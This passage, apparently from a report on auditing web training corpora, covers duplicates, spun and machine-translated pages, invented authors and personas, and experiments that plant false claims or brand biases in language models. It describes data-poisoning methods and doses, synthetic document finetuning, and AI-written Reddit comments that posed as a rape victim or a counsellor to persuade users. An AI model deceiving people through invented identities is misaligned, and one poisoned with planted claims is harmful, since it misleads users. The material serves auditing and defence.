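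Other duplicates come from within a single site. In He and Govindan's crawl sample, about a quarter of the pages that had passed the other filters shared more than half their text with other pages on the same site. *CuraWeb* (2026) describes templates that produce groups of up to hundreds of thousands of pages differing only in a few values, such as salary calculators for different states. News sites also duplicate more than the web in general. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) found that 13.6% of the documents in a news corpus were near copies, compared with 3.0% in C4, a general web corpus, even after earlier attempts to remove duplicates from both.

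A removal rate is therefore only an upper bound on the scraping that the method can recognise. It excludes scraped pages that were reworded enough to escape detection. An auditor can get a closer estimate by sampling groups of duplicates, setting aside those from one address or one site, and checking the rest for a credit or licence. It also helps to look at where copies are concentrated. *Web-scale Content Reuse Detection (extended)* (Ardi and Heidemann, 2014) used hashing to discover copied content and to find clusters of pages where copying is common. A site where nearly every page matches an older page elsewhere is much more suspicious than a site with one shared press release.

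Pages without copies can be worse than pages with them. Penedo and colleagues deduplicated all snapshots together, working backwards from the newest. This kept about 31 billion tokens of a 2013 snapshot and removed 460 billion. They then deduplicated the removed text on its own, and a model trained on it did better than one trained on the kept text. The kept text contained more advertisements and lists of keywords, perhaps because good pages tend to stay online and so appear again in later snapshots.

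Some developers use the number of copies as a weak sign of quality for this reason. *FineWeb2* (2025), which describes a multilingual corpus, reports that repeating documents based on their original number of copies helped even in languages where deduplication made little difference. The count alone doesn't distinguish a reference text that many sites reprint with permission from an article that many sites have scraped.

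Deduplication can also destroy evidence about authorship. Lee and colleagues warn that removing repeated passages could remove only the attribution and leave the content. Dolma's developers removed repeated paragraphs, giving as an example the byline under every article by the same author. Anyone checking a corpus for fake personas should therefore use the text from before deduplication.

### Spun pages

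Before language models, people spun articles with programs that replaced words and phrases with synonyms from a dictionary. One article could yield thousands of versions. Search engines rank a site higher when more pages link to it, so spammers posted these versions on sites that anyone could edit, with links to a site they wanted to promote. They spun the text because search engines had begun to penalise duplicates.

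Zhang, Wang and Voelker (2014), in *DSpin*, studied one popular spinning program. They spun a 482-word article with various settings and compared the versions using four-word shingles. The average similarity ranged from 21% to 61%, while unrelated articles scored 20%. A score of 20% is surprisingly high for unrelated text, so the absolute values are doubtful, but the most heavily spun versions scored barely higher than unrelated articles.

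To compare only the words that the spinning program leaves unchanged, the researchers obtained its synonym dictionary, discarded every word in it, and measured the overlap of the remaining words. Spun versions now scored 75% to 98%, and unrelated articles scored 28%. The method requires the program's own dictionary, so it doesn't work on programs that use a different one.

Zhang and colleagues then applied the method to pages from 797 public wikis that spammers were known to target, which they had crawled in December 2012. They removed exact copies and pages without enough English prose, and the method labelled 52.6% of the remaining 427,881 pages as spun. On a large article directory that prohibited spun text, the figure was 7%. When they checked the groups by hand, they found no unrelated pages grouped together, but 27 of 72 pairs from the wikis were mostly plain copies. The 52.6% therefore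 includes some near copies that the earlier filters missed.

Neither percentage is an estimate for the whole web, because the wikis were chosen for their spam. No later study appears to have measured the share of spun pages on the web as a whole, and old spun pages can still enter a corpus through old snapshots. Language models often do the newer rewording, and pages they reword count toward the machine-written share.

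Spinning is easier to see in science, where many concepts have fixed names. In *Tortured phrases*, Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov (2021) collected odd substitutes for these names from published papers. "Artificial intelligence" had become "counterfeit consciousness", "big data" "colossal information", and an ant colony an "underground creepy crawly" province. They suspected that authors had padded manuscripts with text from rewriting tools, some of which are free online and produce such phrases, but they couldn't rule out automatic translation or text generation.

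In a literature search for 30 of these phrases, the journal *Microprocessors and Microsystems* had the most matches. Its median time from submission to acceptance fell from 161 days in 2018–2020 to 25 days in early 2021. This suggests that reviewers were hardly reading the papers, though it doesn't show who had reworded them.

A public screening tool now checks about 130 million scientific articles for more than 7,000 suspect expressions, according to Clausse, Cabanac and colleagues in *Screening Articles for Tortured Phrases With a Regular Expressions–Based Detector*. An auditor could run the same kind of list over the scientific part of a corpus. The matches would need checking, since some phrases have innocent uses, and the count would be closer to a minimum than to an estimate. The method is much less useful on ordinary web pages, where a phrase like "closest tap" can't be identified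 as a mistake.

### Mass machine translation

A translated copy shares almost no shingles with its original. Corpus builders may not compare the two at all; FineWeb2's developers, for example, deduplicated each language separately. Measuring translated copies requires a method that compares meaning.

*A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues, 2024) starts from an existing collection of sentence pairs from Common Crawl. The collection's makers had used a neural network to place sentences from many languages in one numerical space, where similar meanings lie close together, and had paired near neighbours. Thompson and colleagues merged pairs that shared a sentence, so an English sentence with Spanish and Portuguese partners, for example, became part of a group of three. The merged collection has 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages, from crawls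 made between December 2017 and February 2020.

Of these 6.4 billion sentences, 57.1% belonged to groups that spanned three or more languages. The 6.4 billion include only sentences with at least one match in another language, and just 9.4% of all English sentences in the crawls and 17.5% of French ones had a match. The 57.1% also includes originals, because determining which sentence in a group came first was outside the study's scope. The figure is therefore not the machine-translated share of the web.

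The evidence for machine translation is indirect. Thompson and colleagues scored translation quality with a model trained on human ratings. The average score fell from 74.5 for sentences found in two languages to 68.3 for those found in eight or more, and the decline remained when they compared sentences of equal length. Human translators have no obvious reason to get worse as the number of languages grows, whereas a site that translates automatically can add languages at almost no cost. The kind of text translated also suggests machine translation. Conversation and opinion made up 22.5% of English sentences in two-language groups but 40.1% in groups of eight or more. Most of the sentences the researchers looked up came from low-effort articles, such as six tips for new boat owners, probably written in English to earn advertising money.

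Smaller languages are more exposed because the same batch of translations makes up a larger share of their pages. Suppose a content farm translates a million pages into every language its software supports. The translations would make up 0.5% of the pages in a language with 200 million others, but two thirds in a language with 500,000 others. Consistent with this, Thompson and colleagues found that sentences in the ten languages with the most text belonged to sets of translations spanning 4.0 languages on average, compared with 8.6 for the ten with the least. Languages that no translation system supports are not affected.

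Thompson and colleagues conclude that machine translation makes up a large fraction of all web text in smaller languages. This is plausible, but they measured translation quality only between English, German, French, Japanese and Chinese, and they had no sentence totals for the 36 smallest languages.

Nobody appears to have repeated the study on newer crawls, and its quality figures cover only translation systems from 2020 and earlier. Better systems have made the translations harder to recognise. In *Human vs Machine Translation Detection*, Yemanberhan, Mitra and Eiselen (2026) asked three chatbots from 2025 to tell human from machine translations without seeing the source text. On English legal text, Claude Opus 4 caught 23% of the machine translations and wrongly flagged 26% of the human ones, so its flags did not help tell them apart. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did no better. The chatbots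 did better on Spanish legal text, catching 57% to 60% of the machine translations and wrongly flagging 12% to 16% of the human ones.

Yemanberhan and colleagues trained classifiers to detect machine translation. The classifiers did well on legal text from familiar translation systems, but caught far fewer translations from new systems or on new subjects. Detection improved considerably with longer passages of up to 300 tokens. Thompson and colleagues suggest treating text that appears in many languages at once as suspect. This may be more robust for a corpus, but it would also flag honest multilingual sites, such as those of international organisations.

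General detectors of machine-written text give inconsistent results on translations. *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (2024) describes 57 Italian Wikipedia articles, all translated from the French edition by one editor, that one detector flagged and another did not. If people wrote the French articles, the flag correctly identifies machine-written wording but can mislead readers about where the facts came from.

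Developers now also translate training text deliberately. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) describes a dataset of 4.8 trillion tokens in 36 languages, made by translating a 100-billion-token sample of high-quality, mostly English-centred web text. For the smallest languages, this is more than ten times the largest comparable collection of native text. Its makers disclose that the text is translated and acknowledge that translated text can have an unnatural style and keeps the names, places and cultural references of its English source.

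Translated text seems to be usable as training data. *Scaling, Simplification, and Adaptation* (2025) summarises earlier experiments, including some on Arabic and Indian languages, in which models trained on translations performed on par with models trained on native text. This doesn't contradict Thompson and colleagues' warning, because researchers chose the text translated for these experiments, whereas the mass-translated web consists largely of text produced to earn advertising revenue.

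### What copies do to a model

Since training does not depend on who wrote a text, ten reprints of the sentence about the mill fire have the same effect on a model as ten independent reports in the same words. How often a false claim is repeated may therefore matter more than how many people believed it.

The best-documented result of repetition is memorisation, where a model reproduces its training text word for word. Lee and colleagues trained three 1.5-billion-parameter models, each on a different version of C4: the original, one without near-duplicate documents, and one without repeated passages of 50 tokens or more. They had each model write 100,000 texts without a prompt and counted the tokens that belonged to a 50-token sequence from the training data.

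| Training data | Copied tokens after one pass through the data |
|---|---|
| Original C4 | 1.93% |
| Near-duplicate documents removed | 0.19% |
| Repeated passages removed | 0.14% |

Deduplication cut the models' copying of training text by a factor of ten or more, and the models predicted new text about as well as before or better. The original C4 contained one 61-word sentence about wedding design 61,036 times. When given the opening of a duplicated training document, the model trained on the original C4 reproduced the continuation more than 40% of the time.

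Deduplication doesn't remove the effect completely. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) examined the same models and found that deduplication helped with sequences that had occurred up to about 100 times, but not with more frequent ones. This is probably because deduplication always misses some near copies of very common text.

Repetition can affect a model even when the copies are reworded. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) measured how well an observer could tell from a model's behaviour whether a sequence had been in its training data, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is certainty. The score was 0.59 for a sequence that appeared once and 0.90 for one that appeared ten times. It was still 0.68 when about a third of the tokens in the repeated copies were replaced. A corpus can therefore pass a deduplication test and still contain this kind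 of repetition.

Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, extend this to translations. They compared the changes that a document and its translation would each make to a model's parameters. In weak models the two changes had little in common. In more capable models they pointed increasingly in the same direction, so the translation acted more like a second copy. Kazdan and colleagues summarise the loss with a formula for the number of documents that effectively contribute something new:

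effective number = n / (1 + ρ(n − 1)/K)

Here n is the number of documents, K is the number of distinct meanings among them, and ρ is the degree to which the model treats two versions of one meaning as the same. For example, 1,000 documents with 100 distinct meanings count as 1,000 documents if ρ is 0, about 500 if ρ is 0.1, and 91 if ρ is 1. The formula uses simplified assumptions, and the study's training runs used exact repeats because the models were too small to recognise translations. But it gives a reason why a corpus that worked for a small model may be more repetitive for a large one than it looks.

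The number of times each text recurs matters as well as the total amount of duplication. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) kept repeated documents at 10% of the training tokens and varied only the number of repeats. A medium-sized set of documents repeated many times was the most harmful, wasting about a third of the computing power at the largest scale tested. An audit should therefore report how often the duplicates recur, because the harm can vary widely even when the duplicated share is the same.

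## Identifying invented authors and experts

To show that a persona is fake, an auditor has to show that the person does not exist. A search that finds nobody is weaker evidence than the original text that proves a page was copied, because many real people have left few traces online.

Fake personas on the web come in five main kinds:

- Bylines: a content site credits its articles to an invented writer, often with a portrait and a short biography.
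- Staff pages: a clinic, institute or company presents invented doctors, researchers or managers.
- Testimonials: invented customers praise a product or service.
- Scholarly authors: a paper lists invented researchers, sometimes at real universities.
- Commenters: a forum account claims a job, a background or an experience that nobody behind it has had.

A pseudonym doesn't make someone a fake persona. For example, a forum user who describes their own divorce under a nickname is a real person. A character in a novel isn't a fake persona either, because it doesn't deceive readers.

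The 18 sites that He and Govindan traced to a single advertising account each cover a narrow subject, such as eggs, and each has one fictitious author with an AI-generated portrait and a generic biography. Together the sites hold over 290,000 posts. The smallest has 8,358 and the largest 26,316, so an author who wrote one post a day would have needed 23 years for the smallest site and 72 for the largest. A reader can detect the fraud from these numbers only by looking at a whole site. In a training corpus, each post is a separate document, so the same byline looks ordinary.

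### Names that language models favour

Language models that are asked to invent an expert often use the same few names. In *The Ghost Couple*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) measured this tendency and used it to find invented people on the web. They gave about twenty versions of Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini a set of 30 prompts, such as a request for a short biography of a fictional researcher who studies gut bacteria. They also gave most versions 30 prompts for a pair of experts.

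| Model family | Favourite name | Highest share of responses, one expert | Favourite partner | Highest share of responses with both, two experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Elena Vasquez | 67% | Marcus Chen | 23% |
| Gemini | Aris Thorne | 93% | Lena Petrova | 37% |
| GPT | Elara Voss | 23% | none | – |

Some real people have these names, so a name alone doesn't prove that a page is fabricated. Brzozowski and Chung counted a person as invented only if they could find nobody with that name in the stated field at the stated institution.

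They argue that the models choose names as pairs, at rates that "far exceed chance". Their figures support a weaker claim. In Claude Sonnet 4, the Claude version with the highest pair rate, Elena Vasquez appeared in 60% of the responses to the pair prompts and Marcus Chen in 30%. If the model chose the names independently, both would appear in 18% of responses, or about five of the 30, and they appeared together in seven. Across all nine Claude versions, however, the pair appeared in 26 of 270 responses, about twice the 13 expected from independent choices.

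Thirty prompts give only rough rates. Seven responses out of 30 is 23%, but the 95% interval runs from about 10% to 42%. The pair appeared in none of Claude Sonnet 4.6's responses, but the true rate could still be several percent. Brzozowski and Chung attribute the decline from version to version to deliberate suppression by the developer, but their only evidence is the decline itself, which was uneven. Elena Vasquez's share in the single-expert test was 6% for a version from September 2025 and 30% for one from November. The result for Gemini comes from a single version, and the study doesn't cover newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5, so anyone who uses a list of favoured names will need to update it.

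These names can also pass from one model to another through training data. The investigation began when Brzozowski and colleagues examined models further trained on text written by Claude. Dr. Elena Rodriguez, a name Claude had often used earlier, kept appearing in these models' output across five unrelated subject areas.

Brzozowski and Chung then searched Google for the names. For the pair Claude used most often, they collected 515 web addresses, of which 460 (89%) had both names in the title or description. Because they searched for those names, this percentage doesn't measure how common such pages are. The results included staff pages, testimonials for a security product, and an older website about volcanoes with a new team of experts. They also included novels and audio dramas with characters of those names, which an auditor would have to exclude.

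Some website templates contain the names in their sample testimonials. A site owner who leaves the samples in place publishes testimonials from fake customers without using a chatbot.

### Papers in journals that do not exist

The largest group of fake personas that Brzozowski and Chung found was on Zenodo, an open repository run by CERN, the European physics laboratory. Anyone who uploads a paper there can type in its publication date. Zenodo then issues a DOI, a permanent identifier for the document, and an organisation called DataCite registers it. DataCite's server automatically records the time of registration, which the uploader can't change and anyone can look up.

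Brzozowski and Chung searched Zenodo for two journal titles they had found while looking for the favoured names. The search returned 1,661 records, of which six were genuine papers from a real journal with a similar name. The other 1,655 listed publication dates between 2020 and 2023 and journals that have no entry in Crossref, the main registry of journal articles. But according to DataCite's timestamps, 99% of these records received their DOIs in March and April 2026. The study's monthly counts, 991 for March and 666 for April, add up to two more than the 1,655 total. The uploads averaged about 27 a day for two months, so they were almost certainly automated.

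A late timestamp doesn't prove backdating by itself, because a researcher may upload a 2021 article in 2026 and truthfully enter 2021 as its date. Such a record normally links to the publisher's own DOI, as the six genuine papers did. The timestamps of the 1,655 records are convincing evidence of backdating because none of the records had such a link and the journals that supposedly published them between 2020 and 2023 didn't exist.

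Brzozowski and Chung searched by journal, not by name, yet Elena Vasquez was the most frequent author in the collection, with 77 papers. This suggests that a language model supplied at least some of the author names. However, a search for names that models favour can miss most of the records. Searching for Elena Vasquez alone would have found fewer than one in twenty, and none of the tested models favoured the name of the next most frequent author, Liam Chen, who had 74 papers.

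By May 2026, Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research papers, had indexed none of these records. Any service that collects DataCite's metadata could still pick them up. Brzozowski and Chung did not check whether the papers had reached a training corpus. If they had, even a few could have a disproportionate effect, because academic papers are long and can supply a much larger share of the tokens than of the documents, as they do in Olmo 3's final mix.

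The favoured names also became more common on ResearchGate, a network where researchers post their papers. The number of pages that combined two of six favoured surnames rose sharply from December 2025 and reached 62 in April 2026. Pages that combined two of six comparison surnames, such as Ramirez and Weber, stayed between 2 and 11 a month. Brzozowski and Chung looked at up to three pages of search results per query for the favoured surnames and only one for the others. This probably exaggerates the gap, but it doesn't obviously explain the sudden rise.

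### An invented disease and its author

In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented bixonimania, an eye condition supposedly caused by blue light from screens, to show students how text from the web reaches chatbots. Osmanovic Thunström's team described it in two blog posts and two preprints (papers that have not been peer reviewed). In the Scientific American interview *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström said the work was credited to an academic because a person at a university seemed likely to count for more as a source than a company would. That explanation does not establish whether models treat authorship as a sign of truth.

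The preprints contained many signs that they were fake. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates roughly as "the Lying Loser", and the author's university and its city don't exist. The acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and the methods section stated that the whole paper, including its 50 participants, was made up.

Chatbots repeated the claim anyway. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* describes several replies from April 2024, first reported by *Nature*. Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to excessive exposure to blue light. Some replies answered direct questions about bixonimania, which encourage a chatbot to assume that the condition exists. Others answered questions about symptoms, which are a harder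 test. Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American that, even in response to those questions, the chatbots first went through conjunctivitis, allergies and other real conditions, and suggested bixonimania only after the user had ruled these out and mentioned long hours at a screen.

A paper in the peer-reviewed medical journal *Cureus* on dark skin around the eyes then cited the work and described bixonimania as an emerging condition. The journal retracted the paper on 30 March 2026. *Retraction* (2026) attributes the decision to three irrelevant references, one of them to a fictitious disease, and notes that the authors disagree. Until the retraction, an apparently independent source supported the existence of the invented disease. A corpus builder who removed both preprints could easily have kept that paper.

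The case does not show whether the chatbots learned about bixonimania in training or looked it up. Osmanovic Thunström emphasises training on Common Crawl, but also mentions that chatbots retrieve information from the internet in real time. The first replies came within a few months of the first posts, which fits retrieval better than training, which takes longer. Either way, a single search for the author's university would have exposed the hoax.

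### Personas on forums

Comments are harder to trace than articles because most forum users are anonymous. The largest study of AI on Reddit therefore measures machine-written text, not fake personas. *Machines in the Crowd?* (La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli, 2025) used a detector on about 9 million comments of at least 250 tokens, posted in 51 popular Reddit forums from 2022 to 2024. It counted only comments rated at least 99% likely to be machine-written.

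The monthly share was small almost everywhere, with peaks of 6.3% on a science forum and 7.7% on a men's fashion forum, both in July 2023. Lowering the threshold to 95% doubled the estimated share. The highest peak, 8.5% on a forum for teenagers in February 2023, is doubtful because the detector had flagged comments there even before ChatGPT existed. Those comments were repetitive and lacked punctuation. La Cava and colleagues attribute them to older text generators, but false alarms seem at least as likely, because detectors of this kind often mistake very predictable human text for a model's.

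About 2% of active users posted all the flagged comments, which made up 10% to 40% of what those users wrote. This looks more like people who sometimes use a chatbot than accounts run entirely by software, although the strict threshold misses many machine-written comments.

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich ran an experiment with 34 undisclosed accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post opinions for others to argue against. Language models wrote the comments, in some cases after another model had inferred the other person's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts. The forum's moderators disclosed the experiment in April 2025 in an announcement that the AI Incident Database reproduces as *META* (2025). They listed several invented identities, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor, a Black man opposed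 to Black Lives Matter, and a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital. The researchers said they had reviewed every comment for harm, so human review did not stop these identities from appearing.

In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments, which the moderators had released with Reddit's permission. The archive may be incomplete, since The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives a total of 1,783. Jaidka and Ahmed had a language model label each comment, then checked 100 of the identity labels themselves and found no systematic errors.

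| What the comment contained | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| A claim to authority from personal experience | 64.7% |
| A first-person claim to a social, professional or other identity | 42.9% |
| A claim to formal credentials or professional expertise | 3.9% |

Software wrote the comments, so these experiences and identities were invented. An auditor could check few of them. A claim to be a licensed counsellor can be compared with a register, but no register could confirm or refute most of the personal stories.

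Reddit had removed some of the accounts for breaking its rules before the announcement, but 13 were still active. A low share of machine-written text would not have been a warning either. La Cava and colleagues included r/changemyview in their sample, in the group of discussion forums where they found the least such text, and the experiment began during the last months of their study.

These comments could plausibly reach a training corpus. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) points out that OpenAI has an agreement to train its models on Reddit content. The comments also appear in the released archive and in news coverage. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reprints one invented survivor's story at length. The article makes clear that a bot wrote the story,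 but a corpus that keeps only part of the page could lose that explanation.

The moderators said they would have refused permission for the experiment. The university formally warned the lead researcher and later said the results would not be published, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

### Checking a suspected persona

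Suppose a page about kidney stones has a urologist's byline, with a portrait and the name of a hospital. An auditor checking whether the urologist exists should go back to the page's stored HTML, because text extraction discards image addresses and advertising IDs, and often the publication date.

The first step in checking a doctor named on a web page is to search for the name together with the hospital, then look in the country's public register of doctors, if it has one. If the register is complete, a missing entry is strong evidence that the doctor is invented. Food bloggers and customers quoted in testimonials have no register, and an empty search result for them means little.

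An author's name can also be traced to a real person who had no part in the work. In January 2024 *Cureus* retracted a medical case report after two people complained that they had been listed as authors without their knowledge. According to the journal's notice (2024), the editors couldn't verify the other authors' identities. Searching for a name won't reveal this kind of misuse, but writing to the person might. A platform's verification of an account also proves little about the work. Brzozowski and Chung describe a ResearchGate profile that was verified through a university email address and listed 35 papers on subjects from farming to medical imaging, none of which had been cited. Several of the papers list co-authors with the names that language models tend to generate.

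A real author may also have stopped writing the articles published under their name. One site that He and Govindan found kept the same author name for years while its articles apparently changed from human-written to machine-written. Tracing the name might well confirm that the author exists, but the byline would still misrepresent the source of the newer articles.

The portrait offers separate evidence. Brzozowski and Chung found a clinic's staff page that loaded its portraits directly from a stock photo site, and testimonials whose pictures came from a service that generates fake user profiles for web designers. Where the page has its own copy of the image, a reverse image search may find the same face under other names. A stock photo shows that the picture is not of the named doctor, but the doctor may still be real, because a real clinic may have used placeholders or its staff may not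 have wanted their photos online. A generated portrait has no original for a search to find. One that Brzozowski and Chung examined had a quill floating above a desk, but as image generators improve, auditors can't count on such mistakes.

Dates are most useful when a third party records them, as DataCite does. Most web pages have no independent timestamp, and their owners can enter any date. The first capture in a web archive shows that a page existed by then, but the page may be much older. Date checks also miss fake personas whose publishers give the true date.

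A shared advertising ID can connect personas that look unrelated, because sites with the same ID send their income to the same account. Among 2,093 sites with an advertising ID or a similar tag for sales commissions, He and Govindan found 256 that shared theirs with at least one other site. Honest publishers also run several sites, so a shared owner is not in itself evidence of deception. The check also cannot connect sites without advertising, such as the 32 nearly identical sites He and Govindan found with no advertisements or commission links. These sites linked to customers of a network that sells links to improve search rankings, and their identical software revealed the connection.

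No single check is enough for a typical page. None of these studies estimates what share of web pages have a fake persona. Brzozowski and Chung started from known names and journals, He and Govindan looked for shared owners among sites they had already classified, and the Zurich accounts became known because the researchers disclosed them.

An auditor can estimate the share of invented authors in one corpus by drawing a random sample of pages with a named author and tracing each author by hand. Suppose the auditor samples 400 pages, confirms that 300 of the authors are real, shows that 12 are invented, and can't settle the other 88. The share of invented authors in the sample is then between 3% and 25%. Reporting only the 3% would count all 88 unsettled authors as real.

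## Estimating how fabricated claims change what a model asserts

An auditor who finds that 12 of 400 sampled pages have invented authors can't tell from this whether a model trained on those pages will repeat their claims. To find out, researchers add known claims to training data and compare the resulting model with one trained without them. Their results vary widely, partly because researchers define a model's "belief" differently.

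### What counts as believing a claim

Suppose a flood closed the mill, but several pages in the corpus blame a fire. There are at least four ways to test whether the model has picked up the error:

- Likelihood: the researcher adds up the log-probabilities of the tokens in two competing sentences. If "The mill closed after a fire" scores −9.2 and the same sentence with "flood" scores −9.9, the model finds the fire about twice as likely, since e^0.7 is about 2.
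- Assertion: someone asks the model why the mill closed, and a person or a second model grades the answers.
- Use: the model gets a task that depends on the claim without mentioning it, such as advising on insurance for the building.
- Persistence: the user objects, cites other sources or tells the model to check its answer, and the researcher counts how often the model still blames the fire.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) use these tests and also examine the model's internal activations. They train a probe, a simple classifier, to distinguish ordinary true statements from false ones based on those activations, then check how it labels a planted claim.

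The likelihood test takes little compute, and it works on base models, which often can't hold a conversation. It also detects changes that few users would notice. For example, if training raises the probability of "fire" from 10% to 30% and lowers that of "flood" from 80% to 60%, the model's most likely answer is still "flood".

Asking the model about a claim is closer to what users experience, but the model may agree with the claim just because it appears in the prompt. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) therefore counts only answers that present the claim as the model's own knowledge. When an ordinary Qwen3-8B model agreed with a false claim in its prompt, it almost always named the prompt as the source.

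Sutradhar and Roger also rewarded a further-trained version of this model for using such claims without mentioning the prompt. More of its answers then counted as belief, but they warn that the model may only have learned not to mention the prompt. Because the model was trained to pass the test, its results are weaker evidence of belief.

The persistence test can also mislead if a model retracts every claim that meets an objection, including true ones. Raising the same objections against true claims would reveal this.

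All of these tests need a comparison model trained on the same data without the claim. Otherwise, a model's preference for "fire" might just reflect how often mills burn down. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) describes such a pair of models. One continues pretraining on biographies of 2,000 invented people, half of whom have two conflicting biographies. The other gets the same data minus one biography from each conflicting pair.

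### Brand preferences in small models

Graf and colleagues used the likelihood test to measure how planted text affects a model trained on it. They also estimated how much of this text would reach a corpus. For the test, they chose three pairs of companies: Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. For each pair they wrote 60 short questions with answers that always favoured the same company, for reasons such as safety, cost or comfort. They used 40 of each set for training and 20 for testing.

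They then trained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on web text in which the biased answers made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens. Finally, they instruction-tuned each model on data that contained no biased text.

For each test question, the researchers took the biased answer, swapped the company names to make a second version, and compared the probabilities the model assigned to the two. The score is the percentage of questions on which the biased version had the higher probability, so 50% means no overall preference. Since the two versions differ only in the names, their length and style hardly affect the result. The table gives the change in score, in percentage points, compared with a clean model of the same size.

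| Parameters | Base, 0.001% | Base, 0.01% | Base, 0.1% | Tuned, 0.001% | Tuned, 0.01% | Tuned, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +9.5 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +5.5 | +7.4 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +15.1 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +2.9 | +4.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +18.7 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +3.3 | +2.6 |

At 0.001%, the largest base model shifted almost four times as much as the smallest. This doesn't show that larger models are easier to influence, because they also trained on more text. Graf and colleagues used about 40 tokens per parameter, so the largest model trained on 20 times as many biased tokens as the smallest at the same percentage.

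The difference mostly disappears between models trained on similar amounts of biased text. The smallest model, with 0.01% biased text in its training data, was trained on about 260,000 biased tokens and shifted by 9.5 points. The largest, with 0.001%, was trained on about 520,000 and shifted by 11.2 points. With ten times as much biased text, they shifted by 18.6 and 18.7 points. An audit should therefore report both the amount of text that supports a suspect claim and that text's percentage of the corpus.

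Instruction tuning removed most of the effect, especially in the larger models. The smallest model kept about 40% of its shift at the highest dose, and the largest kept 14%, or 2.6 points.

Even those 2.6 points may be noise. The largest tuned model shifted by almost as much (2.3 points) with a hundredth as much biased text. A real remaining effect should grow with the amount of biased text. All three results for this model use the same clean model for comparison, so if that clean model happened to score low, all three shifts would be too high. In a version of the experiment with differently formatted text, the shift after tuning was −0.3 points.

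The experiment can't show that instruction tuning protects large commercial models even better, because its largest model is tiny by current standards and commercial developers use different post-training. Graf and colleagues also scored the tuned models by likelihood, so their figures don't measure how often a user would get a biased recommendation.

The training text was also unusually repetitive. The planted texts averaged 37.5 words, or roughly 50 tokens, so 40 of them total about 2,000 tokens. At the highest dose, the largest model must have been trained on each one about 26,000 times. A real corpus would contain fewer copies of more varied texts, and it isn't obvious whether that would make the effect larger or smaller.

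Finally, the results for brand preferences may not carry over to claims that most other pages contradict, or to claims that no other page mentions. Web pages disagree about which cars are more comfortable, so a model has no settled answer for the biased text to change.

### Medical misinformation that benchmarks missed

To study claims that can hurt people, Alber and colleagues simulated an attack by putting false medical information into a popular training dataset, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), which summarises their *Nature Medicine* paper. NYU Langone, the medical centre where the team works, says that the dataset was the Pile and that a language model wrote the misinformation.

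*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, reports that harmful completions in response to adversarial prompts increased by 4.8% when 0.001% of the training data was misinformation. The increase could be relative or in percentage points. If 20% of completions were harmful before, the new figure would be about 21% in the first case and 24.8% in the second. The study measured what the models wrote, which is closer to actual harm than Graf and colleagues' likelihoods.

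The poisoned models did as well as before on standard benchmarks, which NYU Langone calls unexpected. A likely explanation is that too few of the questions concern the subject of the misinformation to change the score noticeably. Suppose a medical benchmark has 1,000 questions, and five are about that subject. If the model used to answer all five correctly and now gets them all wrong, its score falls by half a percentage point, which is less than the sampling error of about ±3 points at a score of around 60%.

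An auditor who has found fabricated pages on a subject should ask the model about that subject directly. Open-ended questions are better than multiple-choice ones, because a model may pick the correct answer from a list but still write something false without one.

Alber and colleagues also built a screen for the model's output. It checks medical statements against a knowledge graph, a database of relationships such as which drug treats which disease. In a simulation, it caught 91.9% of the harmful content. The review gives its precision, the share of flags that were correct, as 81.3%, and its F1 score, which combines precision with the share of harmful content caught, as 85.7%. These figures are slightly inconsistent, since that F1 score implies a precision of 80.3%, but by either figure about four in five flags were correct.

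As with detectors of machine-written text, a much larger share of the screen's flags would be wrong where harmful text is rare. If half of the test passages were harmful, a precision of 80.3% means the screen wrongly flagged about 23% of the harmless ones. At the same error rates, if only 100 of 10,000 passages were harmful, the screen would produce 92 correct flags and about 2,200 wrong ones. A system that blocked everything the screen flagged would therefore block many correct answers.

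### Which claims take hold

Graf and colleagues varied the amount of biased text, while Slocum and colleagues kept the exposure high and varied the claims. For each of 24 false claims, Slocum's team had a language model write about 40,000 documents that treated it as true, including news articles, textbook chapters and academic papers. They mixed these with an equal number of ordinary web pages and trained the instruction-tuned model Llama 3.3 70B on the mixture. Researchers call this method synthetic document finetuning.

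The models often did more than repeat the claim. One was trained on the false claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, and this also affected its code for a smart oven and its estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. When a second model argued against the claims over four turns of conversation, the trained models mostly kept asserting them and sometimes argued that the second model should accept them.

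The results depended strongly on how plausible the claim was to begin with.

| Kind of false claim | Example | When challenged | Could a probe distinguish it from true statements? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event after the model's original training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Mostly kept | No, in every case |
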